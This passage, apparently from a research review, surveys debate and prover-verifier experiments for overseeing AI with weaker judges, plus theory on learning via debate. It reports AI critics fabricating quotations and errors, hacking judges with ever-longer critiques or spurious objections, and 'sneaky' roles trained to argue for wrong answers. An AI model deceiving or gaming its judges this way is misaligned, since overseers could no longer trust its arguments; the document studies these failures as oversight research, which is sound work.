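The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable. It also brought her accuracy close to what it was with the stronger judge and no rebuttal, even though she too used more aggressive persuasion.

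In another test, the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. With the weakened judge, the team also told Bob to mislead. Training did not stop him from fabricating errors, but Alice's answers still improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

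These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The team expects debate training to lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players. But a word limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a different model. Kenton and colleagues report that solutions also became more accurate in that experiment, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

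### Whether the critic needs training

In the theory, both provers play well. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested whether this matters. Instead of training the provers, the group sampled many messages and kept those that did best with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or more than 52,000 messages per question.

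On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques did not improve accuracy significantly over using ordinary ones. The main experiment had only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

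Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that training against a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside Alice. The results may differ because many training steps let Alice learn which errors a fixed critic misses, while selecting among 50 solutions does not.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only when the judge's ability was above a certain threshold. The pairs that benefited included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge.

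*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people are better judges than the models that stand in for them. Experiments with weak AI judges could therefore underestimate how much debate would help people, but they don't show how people would cope with a critic trained to exploit them.

### Training the prover-estimator protocol

Guan and Hou trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model in the prover-estimator protocol, where Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. They trained Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth. The questions came from the same kind of reading task as in the earlier debates. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, decided whether sub-claims were true.

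Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she behaved much like the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and all of Bob's estimates were close to 50%.

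| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
| --- | --- |
| Bob's estimates are well calibrated | No consistent improvement |
| Breakdowns into sub-claims are stable | Sub-claims drifted away from the original claim |
| Each player responds well to the other | Alice's strategy barely changed |
| Judgements of the final claims are reliable | Noisy, and only weakly related to the correct answer |

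Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale. They list the small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. Experiments on models that can't break up a claim sensibly don't show how the incentives would affect models that can. Guan and Hou also trained Bob to match the larger models' verdicts on the sub-claims, while in the theorem his payoff is the negative of Alice's. The experiment shows that these models failed to learn the roles, but not whether obfuscated arguments win.

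### Assigned honest and deceptive roles

In a prover-verifier game, developers train the verifier too. One prover tries to convince it of correct solutions and another of incorrect ones, and the verifier learns to tell them apart. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which this training made solutions easier for people to check in limited time. But accuracy on school mathematics reached 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a "legibility tax".

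*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss by separating the two tasks. One model, the solver, first learns to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its "faithful" role and argue convincingly for a wrong one in its "sneaky" role.

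A faithful translator can therefore give a wrong answer, because it has to repeat whatever the solver answered. When the solver is wrong, though, training rewards the translator for being less convincing.

Completeness here means that the verifier accepts the faithful translator's solution whenever it is correct. Soundness means that it rejects every incorrect solution, whoever wrote it. This is the stronger, single-prover form of soundness, so the verifier needs no honest opponent after training. Kim and Lee prove that every equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first yields a faithful translator and a verifier with both properties. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, but such a verifier could solve each problem itself and ignore the explanation.

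In the experiment, the solver and translator were Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The solver answered 57.0% of the 1,024 test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. A prover trained in the older way answered 22.3% correctly. The solutions became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check.

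### How the experiments differ from the theorems

In these experiments both roles start from the same model, which fits the assumption that the provers are equally capable. They depart from the theory in other ways:

| Experiment | Are the provers' rewards opposed? | Who judges? | What is missing from the theory's assumptions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, apart from penalties for length and format | A weaker model that reads the whole debate | A judge against which the correct side can always win |
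| Arcadia Alignment | Yes | A weaker model that gives a one-token verdict | Training, and a search beyond the sampled messages |
| Guan and Hou | No, Bob learns from verdicts on sub-claims | Larger models | Stable arguments and players close to equilibrium |
| Kim and Lee | No, the two roles never answer each other | A smaller model trained on known answers | An exchange between provers, and a perfect verifier |

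None of the four studies uses a protocol like cross-examination, where a proof guarantees that the correct side can win by pointing to one step. All four also use questions with known answers, because accuracy can't be measured without them, but debate is meant for questions whose answers aren't known.

### Learning what convinces the verifier

The theorems assume that both provers know how the verifier will respond. In training they have to find out from its verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Lechner and colleagues, is a theory of this learning problem. A Proposer chooses an answer and defends it with arguments p¹, …, pⁿ, and a Responder replies with r¹, …, rⁿ. A verifier v validates a function h if, for every input x, there is exactly one answer y for which

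∃p¹ ∀r¹ … ∃pⁿ ∀rⁿ : v(x, p¹, r¹, …, pⁿ, rⁿ) = y,

and h(x) is that answer. In words, the Proposer can successfully defend the correct answer and no other.

The definition has to require a single answer because the Proposer goes first whichever answer it defends. If the verifier outputs the Proposer's bit, the Proposer can defend both answers. If the verifier outputs 1 when the two debaters' bits differ and 0 when they match, the Proposer can defend neither. These problems don't arise in a (k, ℓ)-debate, where the answer each prover defends is fixed.

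The debaters know a set of possible verifiers but not which one they face. In each round they receive an input, the Proposer predicts the answer, they debate, and they see the verdict. They never learn the correct answer. A mistake is a round in which the prediction differs from h(x).

The usual objective, winning as many debates as possible, can fail to produce an honest prover. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. The first always leads to the correct verdict. With the second, the verifier outputs whatever the Responder says. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after a loss. Suppose the Responder always agrees with the Proposer. With probability one quarter, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, so it wins every debate and never changes either.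 On average, at least a quarter of all predictions are therefore wrong.

A Responder judged by its worst-case number of losses has no reason to behave differently, because if the Proposer always has an unanswerable argument, the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure the Responder's regret, which is its losses minus the rounds it could not have won. The total number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In the example, a Responder with no regret always objects, and the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

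In a second example, even debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time forever, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The failing Proposer keeps guessing at random on a question whose answer the first verdict revealed. This counts as optimal because other questions could have forced the same regret. A sensible learner would do better, so the example illustrates a weakness of the worst-case criterion more than a problem with opposition between debaters. Lechner and colleagues suggest training cooperative debaters, but this would require both to aim for the right answer, an assumption debate is meant to avoid.

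For cooperating debaters who don't act randomly, the theory gives the exact number of mistakes the best strategy makes in the worst case. The possible runs form a tree in which the environment chooses inputs and verdicts, and the debaters choose predictions and arguments. The debate learning dimension d is the largest number of mistakes the environment can force while its verdicts remain consistent with some possible verifier. The best strategy makes at most d mistakes, and no strategy can guarantee fewer.

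Wrong verdicts make learning much harder. With up to k of them, there are sets of verifiers for which any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, and a randomised strategy makes at most 16kd on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after every prediction, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows with the square root of k.

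The proof uses a single question with 4d possible arguments. If the correct answer is no, the verifier always outputs no. If it is yes, exactly one argument makes the verifier output yes. For d = 10, the two debaters can try two of the 40 arguments per round. If all verdicts are right, they finish trying the arguments in 20 rounds, and they make no more than ten mistakes by alternating their predictions.

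Suppose the environment can make five verdicts wrong, and it chooses the first five times the verifier should have said yes. The debaters then have to try each argument six times, which takes 120 rounds. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each argument is equally likely to be the convincing one, even the best strategy averages about 30 mistakes in those rounds, or six for every wrong verdict.
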